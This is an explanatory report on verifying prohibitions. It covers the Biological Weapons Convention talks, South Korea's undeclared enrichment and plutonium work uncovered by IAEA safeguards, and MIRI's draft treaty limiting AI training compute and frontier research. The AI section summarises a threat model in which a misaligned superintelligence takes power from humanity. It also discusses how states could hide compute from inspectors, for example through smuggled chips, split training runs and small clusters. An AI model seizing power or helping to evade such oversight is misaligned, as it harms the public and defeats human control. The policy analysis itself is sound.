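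Emma Curran and Nir Eyal propose reducing B, the expected gain, by persuading governments that a pathogen able to cause a pandemic is useless as a weapon because nobody can control where it spreads. This is a good argument against using the most dangerous agents, and it does not depend on inspectors finding anything. It would not have worked as well against anthrax, which rarely spreads between people and was central to both the Soviet and the Iraqi programmes.

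### The talks in 2026

The Biological Weapons Convention now has 189 members (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*) but still has no inspectors. In 2022 its members created a working group to recommend ways of strengthening it, with verification as one of seven topics. The group was supposed to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. Its rules require consensus, so one country can block the result, and in December 2025 it failed to agree on a final report (CBW Events, 2025).

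The current proposal on verification is modest. By February 2026, delegations had reached what CBW Events (2026) called a clear consensus that the treaty's next review conference, in 2027, should set up another working group, this time on compliance and verification. In August they argued about what the group should discuss. The United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding", and India wanted any future arrangement to apply equally to all members. A facilitator proposed three broad subjects taken from the treaty, according to a United Nations transcript: prohibited activities, agents and their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery.

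That compromise settled most of the remaining text on verification. By the end of August, delegations had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The talks may be further from success than that figure suggests, because agreement on any paragraph lapses if the whole report fails, and Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identifies export controls as particularly difficult, because some members want easier access to biological technology while others insist on their right to refuse a sale.

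By December 2025, 117 BWC members, about 62% of the total, had submitted voluntary declarations for that year, a record for the sixth year in a row (CBW Events, 2025). But the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) acknowledged that voluntary openness is no substitute for verification. A country with a secret programme can leave it out of its declaration.

The working group has five days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. If it succeeds, the review conference can create the new group on verification, which would have to negotiate any inspections almost from the beginning. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, had heard individual delegates wonder whether a different forum might work better, and he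 suggested the Geneva Protocol as the obvious choice. That treaty bans only the use of biological weapons, so it could support an investigation after an attack but not an inspection of a laboratory secretly preparing for one.

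## Undeclared nuclear experiments in South Korea

Unlike research on biological weapons, nuclear research has permanent international inspectors, who work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In August 2004, South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a state-backed institute had enriched uranium four years earlier without reporting it. The inspectors then found other unreported work dating back to 1979.

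Enriching uranium raises its share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, above the natural level of about 0.7%. Power reactors mostly use uranium enriched to 3–5%, and weapons usually need about 90%. Plutonium, the other main bomb material, forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor and has to be chemically separated from it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows its members to enrich uranium and separate plutonium for peaceful purposes if they report the work. South Korea broke this rule by failing to report, so the rule resembles a licensing regime more than an outright ban.

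### Declarations and material accounting

South Korea's safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect in November 1975. Under such an agreement, a government declares its nuclear material and the facilities that use it, then reports any changes. Inspectors check this information by counting fuel assemblies, weighing and analysing material, and using seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved it between visits.

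Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships out 150 kg. It should have 1,050 kg left, but inspectors measure 1,047 kg. If their measurements are accurate to within 0.5%, or about 5 kg, the missing 3 kg may be a measurement error, and they could not detect a missing gram.

The IAEA therefore concentrates on "significant quantities", each roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. One significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 20%, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. Inspectors use these figures to set priorities, but states must still report smaller amounts.

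Accounting also cannot reveal material that a state has never declared.

### Environmental sampling and the Additional Protocol

After the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, governments wanted the IAEA to look harder for undeclared activity. One new technique was environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and a laboratory analyses the particles on it. The mixture of isotopes in uranium particles can show whether somebody enriched the uranium or put it in a reactor.

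Sampling can detect very small experiments. A uranium particle a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about ten trillionths of a gram, so 200 milligrams of uranium could form 20 billion of them. If only one in a million settled in the room, 20,000 would remain for inspectors to find.

Governments also negotiated the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that requires states to declare more and lets inspectors visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples there. States must declare uranium mines, every building on a nuclear site, and research related to nuclear fuel even if it uses no nuclear material. Without the protocol, the IAEA can still request a "special inspection" of an undeclared site. It rarely does, because making the request amounts to an accusation, much like requesting a challenge inspection for chemical weapons.

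South Korea signed the protocol in June 1999, but it did not take effect there until 19 February 2004.

### Five kinds of unreported work

The dates below come from *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), a report by the IAEA's director general to the governments on the agency's board.

| Work | When scientists did it | When South Korea disclosed it | Delay |
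|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment of uranium | 1979–1981 | 21 October 2004 | About 23 years |
| Production of natural uranium metal | 1980s | August to November 2004 | About 15 to 25 years |
| Plutonium separation | April–May 1982 | 31 March 2004 | Almost 22 years |
| Preparatory laser research with uranium | 1993–1996 | August to November 2004 | About 8 to 11 years |
| Laser enrichment of uranium | January–May 2000 | 23 August 2004 | Over 4 years |

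The laser enrichment took place at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) in Daejeon. It produced about 200 milligrams of uranium with an average enrichment of 10%, although some reached 77%. South Korea said that the scientists then stopped the work and dismantled the equipment. It first declared three experiments, but the IAEA counted at least ten related ones between 1993 and 2000.

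The plutonium case involved false records. In May 1982 South Korea listed a small fuel assembly as still inside a research reactor in Seoul, although scientists had already dissolved it. The following year it reported the assembly as discarded and never irradiated.

In November 1997 the IAEA found two particles containing plutonium in samples from the Seoul site. Its analysts were cautious because they had little experience using the technique in that kind of facility. The IAEA raised the matter with South Korea in December 1999, but South Korea did not admit to separating plutonium. Further samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and South Korea admitted the experiment five months later. The first physical evidence came 15 years after the work, and the admission came more than six years after that.

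### Refused visits and a confession

The IAEA was also suspicious of the laser work before anyone admitted to it. It asked to visit KAERI's laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003. Because it had requested the visits as voluntary "transparency" measures, South Korea could refuse, and did both times. Inspectors entered the centre in March 2004, once the protocol was in force, but South Korea would not let them take samples until it had submitted its first declaration. It still insisted that its laser enrichment research used no nuclear material.

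That declaration was due within 180 days of the protocol taking effect. Kang, Suzuki and Hayes (2004), in *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, reported that KAERI confessed the experiments to the science ministry in late June because they would be hard to keep secret once inspectors could take samples. Kang and his co-authors are nuclear policy analysts who wrote within weeks of the news, so their explanation of KAERI's motive is an informed judgement rather than a scientist's own account. The timing supports their judgement, since KAERI had kept quiet for four years and confessed four months after the protocol took effect.

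But the prospect of sampling had not prevented the experiments, which began about seven months after South Korea signed the protocol. Kang and colleagues suggest that KAERI expected to hide them because the amount of uranium was so small.

### Who authorised the experiments

South Korea first said that a small group of scientists had acted on their own initiative, according to Fox News. It later told the IAEA that KAERI's president had authorised the laser experiments and that about 14 scientists took part. The institute's president at the time of the disclosure, Chang In Soon, called the amount of uranium "so small it's almost invisible", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enriched Uranium Was Only Tiny Amount, S. Korea Says*.

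South Korea maintained that its government had neither known of nor authorised any of the experiments, and that the scientists who separated plutonium had acted purely out of scientific interest. Other governments had some reason to doubt this, because South Korea had pursued nuclear weapons in the 1970s until the United States pressed it to stop. *IAEA*, an Arms Control Association news report on the case, cites a diplomatic source in Vienna who thought that more senior officials had probably known about the laser work. The source pointed to the number of scientists, the expensive equipment and the earlier attempts to deceive inspectors.

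No public evidence proves that ministers ordered the work. The officials who denied the laser work between 2002 and 2004 either knew about it or relied on assurances from an institute they were supposed to supervise. Even if they did not know, South Korea was still responsible, because the safeguards agreement binds the state. None of the 14 scientists is known to have alerted the IAEA, so the case is another example of colleagues keeping quiet about forbidden work.

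### Far below a significant quantity

| Material | Amount | Significant quantity | Share of a significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 in the laser-enriched uranium | About 20 mg | 75 kg | About 1 part in 3.7 million |
| Plutonium in the separated solution | Under 40 mg | 8 kg | Under 1 part in 200,000 |
| All plutonium formed in the fuel assembly | About 0.7 g | 8 kg | About 1 part in 11,000 |
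| Natural uranium metal | About 154 kg | 10 tonnes | About 1 part in 65 |

Material accounting could not have detected the first two amounts. There was enough uranium metal to weigh on an ordinary scale, but South Korea had never declared it. South Korea used some of it as raw material for the laser enrichment, so even perfect checks on the declared stock would have missed those experiments.

Environmental samples can reveal an activity without showing how much of it took place. In 2004 the IAEA could not confirm how much uranium metal South Korea had made, because the laboratories had been gone for ten years. The samples were more useful for testing specific claims. South Korea said that some of its uranium came from a former coal mine, but samples contained depleted uranium, which is left over from enrichment rather than mined.

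The small quantities are reassuring about weapons, but they don't show how much the scientists learned. A team that has enriched a few milligrams of uranium knows that its method works, though it would need much larger equipment to produce enough for a bomb. This is why the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, said the nature of the unreported work made it a matter of serious concern, despite the small amounts.

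### The Board's decision and the discipline that followed

On 26 November 2004 the IAEA's Board of Governors, which represents member governments, ended its discussion without adopting a resolution. In a statement, the chair repeated the phrase "serious concern" (IAEA, 2004). The chair also noted that the quantities were not significant, that there was no sign the experiments had continued, and that South Korea was cooperating.

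The Board did not formally find South Korea in non-compliance, which would have required it to report the country to the UN Security Council. Goldschmidt, who was head of safeguards at the IAEA during the investigation, argued in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009) that South Korea had clearly broken its agreement and that the Board had set an "unfortunate precedent", partly for political reasons. He pointed out that South Korea was taking part in talks about North Korea's nuclear programme, and that the Board had not yet formally ruled on Iran's more serious violations.

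*Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay, 2015) describes disagreement within the American government over a referral. Some officials did not want an ally treated like Iran. John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, suggested that a referral could help show that South Korea was not seeking weapons, but others suspected him of preparing the way for a case against Iran. South Korea lobbied hard against a referral. Inter Press Service, citing the *Washington Post*, reported that South Korean officials had threatened ElBaradei's re-election to keep the enrichment out of his report. Any such threat failed, because his report described the enrichment in detail.

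The penalties at home also seem to have been modest. Findlay, citing ElBaradei's memoir, reports that South Korea dismissed staff and set up a new oversight organisation, but mentions no prosecutions. In 2006 the government opened the Korea Institute of Nuclear Nonproliferation and Control, a specialist body separate from KAERI. The biggest change in South Korea's legal obligations had come before the scandal, when the Additional Protocol took effect.

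These reforms did not fix every problem. The Korea Times (2007) reported in August that KAERI had lost the uranium it was keeping as evidence of the experiment. Even so, the IAEA found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities in South Korea for 2007, and concluded that all nuclear material there was in peaceful use.

### Success for wider access or a late discovery

The Board thought the case showed that the Additional Protocol was useful. An article by Hayes, Kang and others, quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *Hayes Says ROK Cover-Up Demonstrated Importance of Inspections* (2004), also argued that the new inspection provisions worked. The timing is good evidence for this. Inspectors had been visiting South Korea under its safeguards agreement for more than 28 years, but most of the secret work came out within nine months of the protocol taking effect.

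However, sampling had detected the plutonium in 1997, before the protocol was in force. Kang and colleagues report that KAERI allowed the sampling although it did not have to. Sampling therefore deserves some of the credit that the Board gave to the protocol. The IAEA might have resolved the plutonium question sooner if it had trusted its first results.

Critics can also fairly say that the system detected none of the experiments while they were under way, since all of them had ended before South Korea admitted to them. The delay matters less than it would for a dangerous pathogen, because a state that has enriched 200 milligrams of uranium still needs a much larger plant to make a bomb, and inspectors may have time to stop it.

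The light punishment is easier to defend than the delay, because punishing South Korea severely might have made other governments less willing to admit to old experiments. But the IAEA Board could have found South Korea in non-compliance without imposing severe penalties. In March 2004 it had found Libya in non-compliance after Libya renounced its weapons programme, and reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only". Libya faced no new sanctions as a result. Goldschmidt proposed treating South Korea the same way, even years after the event. Wolfsthal (2004) argued in *Seoul Should Not Fear the United Nations Security Council* that a referral would have demonstrated South Korea's openness and given North Korea an example to follow.

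Goldschmidt's approach would have kept most of the incentive to confess while recording that the violation mattered. It would also have been easier to defend against accusations of favouritism. He noted that some of Iran's undeclared experiments also used small amounts of material, including 1.6 kg of a uranium compound used to test centrifuges. He did see a difference between the countries, because there was no sign of military involvement in South Korea. The Board could have acknowledged that difference in a formal finding.

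### Published papers and satellite images

South Korea's oldest undeclared experiment involved chemical enrichment, on which its scientists had published papers, according to The Irish Times' *South Korea made close to bomb-grade uranium*. The government declared the work only after the IAEA, drawing on open sources, asked about it. Publication had made the work discoverable, but someone still had to compare the papers with South Korea's declarations.

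The IAEA now makes such comparisons when it evaluates each country. Its analysts search scientific papers, news reports and trade information for activities missing from the country's declarations. The agency can ask the government for an explanation and, where the Additional Protocol applies, visit the site and take samples.

This method also worked in Egypt, where Findlay reports that safeguards staff noticed publications describing undeclared nuclear work. Inspectors visited in October 2004, and Egypt turned out to have left various materials and experiments out of its reports, including 67 kg of an imported uranium compound. Some people treated the publications as a mitigating factor, since Egypt had done little to hide the work. Goldschmidt objected that a state could then publish something about a clandestine programme and later call its failure to declare the programme a minor oversight.

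Analysts can monitor larger sites by comparing commercial satellite images taken at different times, looking for new buildings, earthworks or changes in activity. In Syria, images showed people landscaping some sites and removing large containers shortly after the IAEA asked to visit. Inspectors can use such images to decide where to go and what to ask, but the images would probably not have exposed the South Korean experiments, which took place inside existing research buildings.

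In 2003 ElBaradei acknowledged that the IAEA would continue to have trouble detecting laboratory-scale laser work, but thought the agency was highly unlikely to miss an industrial plant. Satellite imagery and nuclear material accounting are better suited to finding plants, while inspectors looking for laboratory work depend more on publications, informants and particles left on surfaces.

Even particles can be hard to interpret. In 2007 and 2008, inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium at an Egyptian research centre. Egypt suggested that they had arrived on contaminated transport containers, but the IAEA could not identify the source. Because particles can be carried in from elsewhere, inspectors may need records and interviews to establish whether anyone enriched uranium at a site.

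## Proposed limits on training large AI systems

Developers train an AI system, such as a chatbot, by having computers repeatedly adjust the numbers that determine how it behaves. They measure the computation used in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. Systems trained with more FLOP have generally been more capable, so some researchers want governments to ban training above a set number of FLOP.

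Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, drafted a treaty imposing such a ban. MIRI published it in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. No state has adopted the treaty, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. They mention a 2024 agreement between the United States and China that restricts AI control over nuclear weapons, but it does not limit training.

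### Why limit computing

Scher and colleagues want to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They argue that developers do not write an AI system's behaviour by hand and cannot reliably give it the goals they want. If a system had the wrong goals and was capable enough to take power from humanity, it might cause human extinction, and nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% of whom saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. The survey shows that the worry is common among experts, but it does not measure the risk itself.

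The draft describes limits on what AI systems can do as preferable, but nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it. Developers can estimate a training run's FLOP in advance, and large runs require expensive, specialised chips that inspectors can count. Like the 14-day limit on embryo research, a FLOP limit means inspectors do not have to judge anyone's purpose. The draft presumes that unauthorised development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence.

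However, FLOP is an imperfect measure of danger. In an earlier MIRI survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) doubt that it will remain good enough, because substantial danger is likely to come from modifying or running existing systems. A limit on training does not stop people from using a dangerous system once it exists. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to act before anyone builds such a system, and they concede that acting later would require much more invasive controls.

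### The thresholds

| Activity | Amount | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new system | Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Training a new system | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs a report, advance approval and monitoring |
| Training a new system | Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a system that predates the agreement | Over 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Keeping AI chips together or networked | Over 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

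One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would exceed that threshold by accident. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares sixteen H100s to the computing cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

The 10²⁴ limit would forbid training that was already common. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese system, used about three times that much computation, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 systems above the limit. Scher and colleagues set it low partly to allow for improvements in training methods. Their draft allows exceptions for activities that the inspectorate considers safe, such as some medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

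### How long 16 chips would need

An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second in the draft's standard number format, so sixteen can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. Chips rarely reach their full speed in training. At 40% of that speed, the sixteen chips would perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and would need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴.

Scher and colleagues give shorter times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 50% utilisation and a less precise number format in which the chip works twice as fast. On either set of assumptions, a small undeclared cluster could easily reach the level at which its owner must report a training run. Since nobody would be monitoring the chips, the authorities would depend on the owner to report it. Reaching the forbidden level for a new system would take long enough to discourage most people.

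The limit on further training is easier to break. At 40% utilisation, 16 chips would reach 10²³ FLOP in six months, or in 73 days on the paper's assumptions. This matters because developers have already released many capable systems for anyone to download. The 16-chip rule helps enforce the ban on large new systems much more than the ban on large modifications to old ones.

### Better algorithms lower the computing needed

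Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less computing. Both MIRI papers cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued for three years, a system that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need about 3.7 × 10²², and 16 chips at 40% utilisation could train it in about ten weeks. The limit on undeclared clusters would have to fall from 16 chips to less than one to give the same protection.

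Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing required by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. To handle surprises, the draft lets the head of its inspectorate tighten the thresholds immediately for 30 days, after which the governing council must approve the change.

If thresholds kept falling, inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong, so the draft also restricts research into better algorithms. Without that restriction, a computing limit would probably work for only a few years.

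### The inspection body and the penalties

An Executive Council, initially with only the United States and China as members, would govern the agreement by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the thresholds. Anyone planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to give this body their code, their data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would then visit the site, and the run could not begin without written approval from both.

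The draft leaves governments to enforce the limits on people and companies in their own territory. If a government itself breaks the agreement, the Council can impose extra monitoring, require the country to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. If there is credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement, any member may take "Protective Actions", including against countries that never joined. These actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres.

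These penalties are severe, but the expected gain from cheating could also be enormous, because a government might believe that superintelligence would give it a decisive advantage over its rivals. If it valued that advantage as much as it feared the punishment, the chance of being caught and punished would have to be above 50% to deter it. Scher and colleagues hope that leaders will come to see superintelligence as a threat to whoever builds it, which would remove most of the expected gain.

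False alarms could also do great harm if they led to military action, as the 2003 invasion of Iraq showed. The draft requires a state that takes a Protective Action to publicly identify its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. This statement would help other governments test the claim, but the state may delay it for security reasons until after it has attacked. The Council also would not review whether the action was justified until it had begun.

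### Counting chips from factory to data centre

To verify the limits, inspectors would first need to know where the chips are. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors in them. TSMC and its competitors depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that can make cutting-edge AI chips.

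Under the draft, inspectors would track chips from manufacture through testing, packaging and sale to installation in a declared data centre. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction, so that nobody could report working chips as scrap.

Finding the chips that companies have already sold is harder. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that millions of these chips existed and that they knew of no central register. The draft gives governments 120 days to find and declare every cluster above the limit. They would start by requiring owners to report and checking the reports against the sales records of chip and server manufacturers.

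Nuclear inspectors have to allow for errors in weighing and analysing uranium, but chips can be counted exactly and can carry unique identifiers. If a data centre declares 10,000 chips and 100 of them are missing, an inspector who looks for 300 of the declared chips, chosen at random, has about a 95% chance of noticing that at least one is gone. This works only if the identifiers are difficult to fake, and Scher and Thiergart warn that ordinary serial numbers would not stop a determined state.

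Even a small discrepancy in a national chip register could involve enough chips for a forbidden training run. If a country's records showed sales of 1 million H100s and inspectors found 99% of them, the remaining 10,000 could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days at 40% utilisation. South Korea's undeclared uranium was a similarly minor discrepancy, but it was far too little for a bomb.

### Evidence from smuggled chips

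American export controls offer some evidence of how well governments can track chips. The United States restricts sales of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation.

Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. They cite no source, and the tenfold range suggests a rough guess. At 2025 prices, that many chips would be worth between $3 billion and $31 billion. If the true number is 100,000, the smuggled chips could together perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours.

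This result is discouraging for chip tracking, but it is not quite a fair test of the draft. A government that did not agree to the export controls has little reason to help enforce them, while every member of the agreement would have a duty to find undeclared clusters. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, which would be more thorough than asking sellers where buyers plan to use them. But chips already smuggled may be missing from the inspectors' initial records, so the draft calls for monitoring black markets and repair shops, and for undercover operations against traders.

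Chips that report their own location would make smuggling easier to detect. In one design, servers at known places send a signal to the chip and measure how quickly it responds. A fast response shows the chip is nearby, because no signal can travel faster than light. Scher and Thiergart rate this as highly feasible but expect it to take two to four years. The main weakness is the secret digital key each chip needs to prove its identity. Scher and Thiergart doubt existing chips protect their keys well enough against a capable state.

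Scher and colleagues suggest adding weaker location checks to existing chips through software updates, bundled with security fixes to give owners a reason to install them. An owner with something to hide could still decline the update. Among other immediate steps, they urge the US government to form a group to plan how location checks would work.

### Finding undeclared data centres

If some chips are missing, inspectors have to look for the buildings that house them. AI chips use a lot of electricity and turn it into heat. A single H100 draws about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home. The largest data centres need substations and transmission lines that satellites can photograph, and their waste heat shows up in thermal images. Smaller sites are much harder to find:

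| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation | Power for the chips alone | Usefulness of satellite images, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 70 MW | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 7 MW | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 0.7 MW | Somewhat useful |
| 100 | 10 months | 70 kW | Not relied on |
| 16 | 5 years | 11 kW | Not relied on |

Training at the largest sites could exceed the limit in hours, so inspectors must find these sites before training begins. They take much longer than that to build, and their construction is visible. For smaller sites, Scher and colleagues rely more on supply records, informants and inspections. They also suggest visiting other heavy users of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, to confirm that they are what their operators claim.

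The two MIRI papers differ on how small a data centre this search could find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious. They suggest that a search for buildings may be effective if only sites with more than about 50,000 chips matter, but that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000. A 5,000-chip cluster needs about 6 megawatts in total, and around 500 data centres worldwide already have a capacity above 10 megawatts. Most of those do ordinary computing, so flagging sites for high electricity use alone would produce many false alarms.

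The draft's timetable also shows the difficulty of finding small sites. Its main text requires governments to declare every covered cluster within 120 days, but according to an appendix, the search for clusters of between 16 and 100 chips is expected to take up to two years.

Developers can also divide one training run among several sites, which weakens any method that depends on finding a single huge building. Google has trained its Gemini systems across more than one data centre. Scher and Thiergart consider a 100,000-chip run split among 20 sites of 5,000 chips each. Even if this made the run 30% more expensive, a government determined to cheat could afford it. They conclude that inspectors should concentrate on tracking chips, because a chip missing from the register is suspicious wherever it is. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they are networked to work together, even in different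 cities, but inspectors would still have to discover the connection.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

The draft allows people to keep using existing AI systems, so most chips in declared data centres would have lawful uses. Inspectors would therefore need to distinguish training from inference (running an already trained system), although both consist of the same basic arithmetic.

One approach is to account for all the time the chips spend working. At 40% utilisation, a single H100 would need about 29,000 days to perform 10²⁴ operations. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month, so a forbidden run would take up just under 10% of them. To rule one out, the operator would have to account for more than 90% of the chips' time that month. If 5% were unexplained every month, there would be enough missing time for a forbidden run within two months. The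 operator of a data centre with 100,000 chips would have to account for about 99% of each month.

Operators could keep a log of every task, but inspectors would need to check that it was true. They could rerun some of the tasks on other computers to see whether the results matched. This would require a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak secrets, because the tasks could reveal a company's or government's most valuable code. Scher and Thiergart say that building one would be very difficult.

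Another approach is to make large-scale training impractical by slowing communication between groups of chips. During training, chips have to exchange large amounts of data, whereas a system that answers questions in text can run on a small group of chips with little outside communication. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of about 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between them. They could use cameras to check that nobody changed the cables, and would not need to read any code. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising options if governments need verification soon. However, it could prevent some lawful work, such as generating video, and new training methods might need less communication.

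Inspectors could also read the code, which requires no new technology but does require a great deal of trust. Scher and Thiergart observe that physical and code access can often substitute for technology that is not yet ready. A government that wants to reveal less would first have to help develop better devices.

### Which methods are ready

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long it would take to design and introduce each method:

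| Method | Technical feasibility | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images of construction and power supplies | High | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of what enters and leaves a data centre | High | Under 2 years |
| Location checks by signal timing | High | 2–4 years |
| Chips or seals that reveal tampering | High | 1–5 years |
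| Secure processor attached to each chip, in a tamper-proof case | Medium | 2–5 years |

They have low confidence in most of these figures, which also assume a political effort similar to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. With less support, the work would presumably take longer. The last method could be the most powerful, because a secure processor could report or restrict what its chip does while keeping the code secret. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Scher and colleagues said in 2025 that they knew of no significant recent progress on controls built into the chips, and that two to five more years still seemed the best estimate.

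Baker and colleagues organise the methods into six layers. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The layers that depend on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. The technical layers can probably be circumvented until researchers solve several problems, including how to detect a flaw that a manufacturer deliberately built into a chip.

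Both surveys therefore reach a similar conclusion about what is available now, but Scher and Thiergart's is more useful for planning a timetable, and Baker and colleagues' is more useful for deciding how to combine methods. Baker and colleagues argue that each layer could verify compliance on its own if states fully implemented it. If six independent layers each had a 50% chance of missing a violation, the chance that all six would miss it would be under 2%. With only the three layers that depend on people, it would be 12.5%.

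However, those three are unlikely to be independent. A government that frightens its staff into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews. Insiders in the South Korean and Soviet cases mostly kept quiet. Scher and colleagues expect AI researchers to be more willing to speak because they may fear superintelligence. The draft also offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. It is reasonable to hope that insiders will speak, but the earlier cases suggest that governments should not depend on it.

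The six layers are also meant for projects much larger than the draft's limits. Baker and colleagues consider projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. At 40% utilisation, 5,000 H100s would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, 15 times the amount the draft forbids. Methods that reliably caught a project of that size could still miss one just over the limit, and they would not be designed to find clusters of 17 chips.

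### When a state refuses access

Any member could request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, but the Executive Council would have to approve it by consensus. While the United States and China are the Council's only members, either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an accused country cannot stop a challenge inspection alone. The draft's consensus rule would also let either country block formal penalties against itself.

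Once the Council approved an inspection, the country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, foreign officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The draft allows up to 20 inspections a year in each country. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever asked for a challenge inspection, so a generous limit may matter less than whether governments are willing to request inspections at all.

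Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China would each run their own verification effort rather than rely on the Council. Each country would use its intelligence agencies and everything the Technical Body learned. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could also treat refusal to cooperate as a violation, as the failed protocol on biological weapons would have done.

Military and intelligence data centres are likely to cause the most disputes. The draft allows these sites to use more automated monitoring and admit foreign inspectors less often, but much of the technology for this does not exist yet. If inspectors cannot confirm what a site's chips are doing, the operator must switch the chips off. Defence ministries would then have to choose between admitting foreign inspectors and switching off their chips, and many ministries would probably refuse to do either.

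The main reward for allowing access is being able to buy AI chips, since members would stop selling them to countries outside the agreement. This should persuade countries that import their chips. It would put less pressure on China, which is developing its own chip industry, and on the United States, whose companies design most of the world's AI chips. A member that left would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, but a government leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply.

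MIRI suggests that the two countries could work up to an agreement in stages. They would begin by tracking their own chips and sharing limited information, then notify each other of major training runs, and later test verification methods together before accepting binding limits. This would show how much access each side was willing to give before either depended on it. In the meantime, however, companies would continue to sell chips and improve their algorithms, so when the limits took effect, inspectors would have more hardware to find and would need to monitor smaller clusters.

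## A proposed ban on research that advances frontier AI

Scher and colleagues included a research ban in their draft agreement because better algorithms would soon undo a limit on computing. The ban targets frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but think it is necessary here, partly because someone might find a very different approach to AI that needs little computing. Counting chips would not detect such a project.

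### What the draft forbids and who decides

Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- better methods of training general-purpose systems
- ways of training a system across scattered, unmonitored sites
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

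More efficient chips use less electricity, so they would make a secret data centre easier to hide. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

The inspectorate's Research Controls division, with a representative from each member state, would decide which restricted research is "controlled" and which is "prohibited". Scientists could continue controlled research under monitoring. The division would answer researchers' questions about the boundary and could move it as the field changed. Member states would have to prevent prohibited research in their territory and could not fund, host, teach or publish it. The list of duties is long because a company in one country could otherwise hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

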